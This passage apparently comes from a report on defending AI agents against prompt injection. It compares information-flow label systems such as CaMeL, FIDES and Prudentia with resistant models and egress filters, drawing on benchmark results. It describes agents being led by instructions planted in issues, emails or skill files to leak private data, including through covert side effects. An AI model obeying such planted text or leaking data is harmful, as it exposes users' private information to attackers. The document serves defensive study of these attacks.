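Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea in 2025 as CaMeL. Its planning model writes a program for the task. The program stores the results of tool calls in variables and passes them from one tool to the next without the planner reading them. The system checks the labels on the data before each consequential call.

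*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version. In CaMeL the plan can't depend on what the tools return. The FIDES planner can open a variable if it has to, but the session then counts as untrusted. The planner can also ask the second model a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and request a yes or a no, which leaves very little room for an injected instruction.

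In issue triage, the planner would fetch an issue without reading it. The second model would draft a reply from the issue and the public code, and the planner would post the draft. An instruction planted in the issue could still spoil the reply, but it couldn't make the planner open a private repository.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated settings. They paired each task with every attacker goal in its setting and planted instructions written by someone who knew the agent's tools. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on.

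No attacks succeeded against a plain agent with policy checks either. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES. The security therefore comes mainly from the policies, and hiding text in variables mostly helps the agent complete more tasks under them. This table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Setting | No defence | Plain agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
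|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies. Its task completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than with no defence. This loss is smaller with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES beat the basic planner by 16 points instead of 8.

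The finding of zero successful attacks also depends on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. They also didn't count cases where planted text altered an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an outside test of CaMeL on the same benchmark, using the CaMeL developers' released code with an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the system that the paper introduces. The researchers had an interest in that comparison, and the adapter may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, recorded attack success rates below 3 per cent against CaMeL with several recent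 models.

### Newer tests and the cost in blocked work

*INFUSE* (2026), which tested command-line agents, reports the least favourable result. For each of five models, the researchers ran 200 combinations of attack and task under a CaMeL-style control and under Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and nine of the ten results had error ranges that overlapped with those of the undefended agent. Progent also cut useful work by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which the researchers measured this effect. The only defence added in this experiment that produced a measurable improvement was one built into the model.

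One possible reason is that a single command can read a file, process it and send it somewhere. A control that checks tool calls can then hardly separate the reading from the sending, much as in the Supabase demonstration, where one tool did both the reading and the writing. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations of the two systems and doesn't refute the earlier results, but a company can't assume that those results hold for an agent with a command line.

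Planning in advance is also harder outside a benchmark of short tasks. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo contained about five tool calls and four branches on average. Plans for operating a desktop computer contained about 41 calls and 40 branches, because the planner had to allow for screens it hadn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the method to groups of agents. Most of the lost work came from protecting each agent separately, and protecting the whole group generally added only a little to the loss.

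Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in such groups without a language model. In most runs, agents divided tasks of 20 tool calls among themselves. Some calls introduced sensitive data, and every agent that handled the data took on its label. The researchers measured the share of calls that ran under a sensitive label or introduced one.

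Direct connections between agents reduced the spread, because fewer agents handled text only to pass it on. With four sensitive calls, routing everything through one central agent affected about 5 percentage points more calls than the ideal layout. Adding agents also helped, but it creates more links that someone has to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190. Restricting sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the spread too.

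None of these layouts removed the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to declassify data. That leaves a person or a rule to make the difficult decision about which text to release, and an attacker would try to influence either one.

Labels can reduce the number of decisions, though. Kolluri and colleagues compared agents running OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. The same agent with labels needed 32, because it asked only when an action failed the policy check, and FIDES needed 19.

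The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It completed 59 per cent of the tasks without asking the user for approval, compared with 50 per cent for FIDES and 24 per cent for the agent without labels. For these results, the researchers assumed that the user approves every legitimate request and stops every attack. Real users do worse, but they might pay more attention if they got 19 prompts instead of 48.

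Prudentia also blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark that uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, and needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 15 to 29 per cent of the GitLab tests, depending on the model, and in 36 to 61 per cent of the Reddit tests. The agents only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which they could do without reading what strangers had written. A triage agent has to use the content of the issue, so the WASP results are little guide to how much of its work it could still do under Prudentia.

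### Resistant models, outside guarantees and egress filters

Some vendors rely partly on models that refuse planted instructions. In Gray Swan's benchmark, single attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in the cases described here. A resistant model helps with every kind of outlet and doesn't block legitimate writes. *INFUSE* also supports this approach for agents with a command line.

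Low rates are less reassuring when attackers can easily make many attempts. If real agents matched the benchmark, an attacker who planted one instruction in each of 1,000 projects could expect about one success. Published rates also depend on which attacks the testers tried. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. PromptArmor's skill file attack on Copilot Cowork also worked with Opus 4.7, despite that model's low rate in the benchmark.

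Many academic researchers therefore want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers bypassed one combination of trained defences every time and 12 others about as easily. *Language-Based Agent Control* and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* both favour labels that software outside the model enforces.

The case for labels is strongest for write-back channels, because the other controls don't compare who may read the data with who can read the destination. It is weaker where nobody has labelled the data or where one command can do everything. Tests so far also suggest that labels would block a lot of useful work, which probably explains why vendors have been slow to adopt them. A company that can afford both labels and resistant models should use them together.

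There is also a good case for keeping egress filters. They still stop the simplest thefts, such as the one in Anthropic's internal exercise, if the destination isn't on the allowlist. GitHub presents its domain allowlist as one layer among several. Salesforce's Trusted URLs and cloud services' tenant restrictions cover some of the hosts and accounts that a plain allowlist leaves open.

A filter can also push an attacker onto a service that keeps records and can close accounts. In the Nx compromise, GitHub disabled the public repositories within hours, which it couldn't have done to the attacker's own server. But the attacker may be no easier to identify, since a new GitHub account is free and the Nx attacker uploaded the data through the victims' own accounts.

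Leaks through side effects, such as download counts, remain the hardest to control. GitHub's security design explicitly leaves covert channels out of scope. Costa and colleagues, however, recognise that outsiders can observe some effects of a visit to a public website, so a label system could treat each fetch as a write. But an agent that had read anything private could then no longer browse the web freely.

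The table compares the controls by type of outlet. Its entries are inferred from how each control works, not from tests against the disclosed attacks.

| Control | Posts, tickets and records | Images and links | Uploads to an attacker's account | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repository per session | Stops leaks from a second repository | Limits what the agent can leak | Limits what the agent can leak | Limits what the agent can leak |
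| Push protection | Stops recognisable keys in scanned GitHub calls | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Human approval | Works if the user reads the text and knows its source | Little effect, as displaying an answer needs no approval | Works only if the agent asks before uploading | Little effect, as reads often need no approval |
| GitHub's integrity filter | Stops planted GitHub text from untrusted authors | Same | Same | Same |
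| Labels listing permitted readers | Stops writes to a wider audience if the labels are right | Works if the image's or link's host counts as a recipient | Works if the upload counts as a write to an outsider | Works if every fetch counts as a write |
| More resistant model | Lowers the odds | Lowers the odds | Lowers the odds | Lowers the odds |
| Domain allowlist | No effect on a service the agent needs | Stops automatic requests to unlisted hosts | No effect if the service is listed | Stops requests to unlisted hosts |
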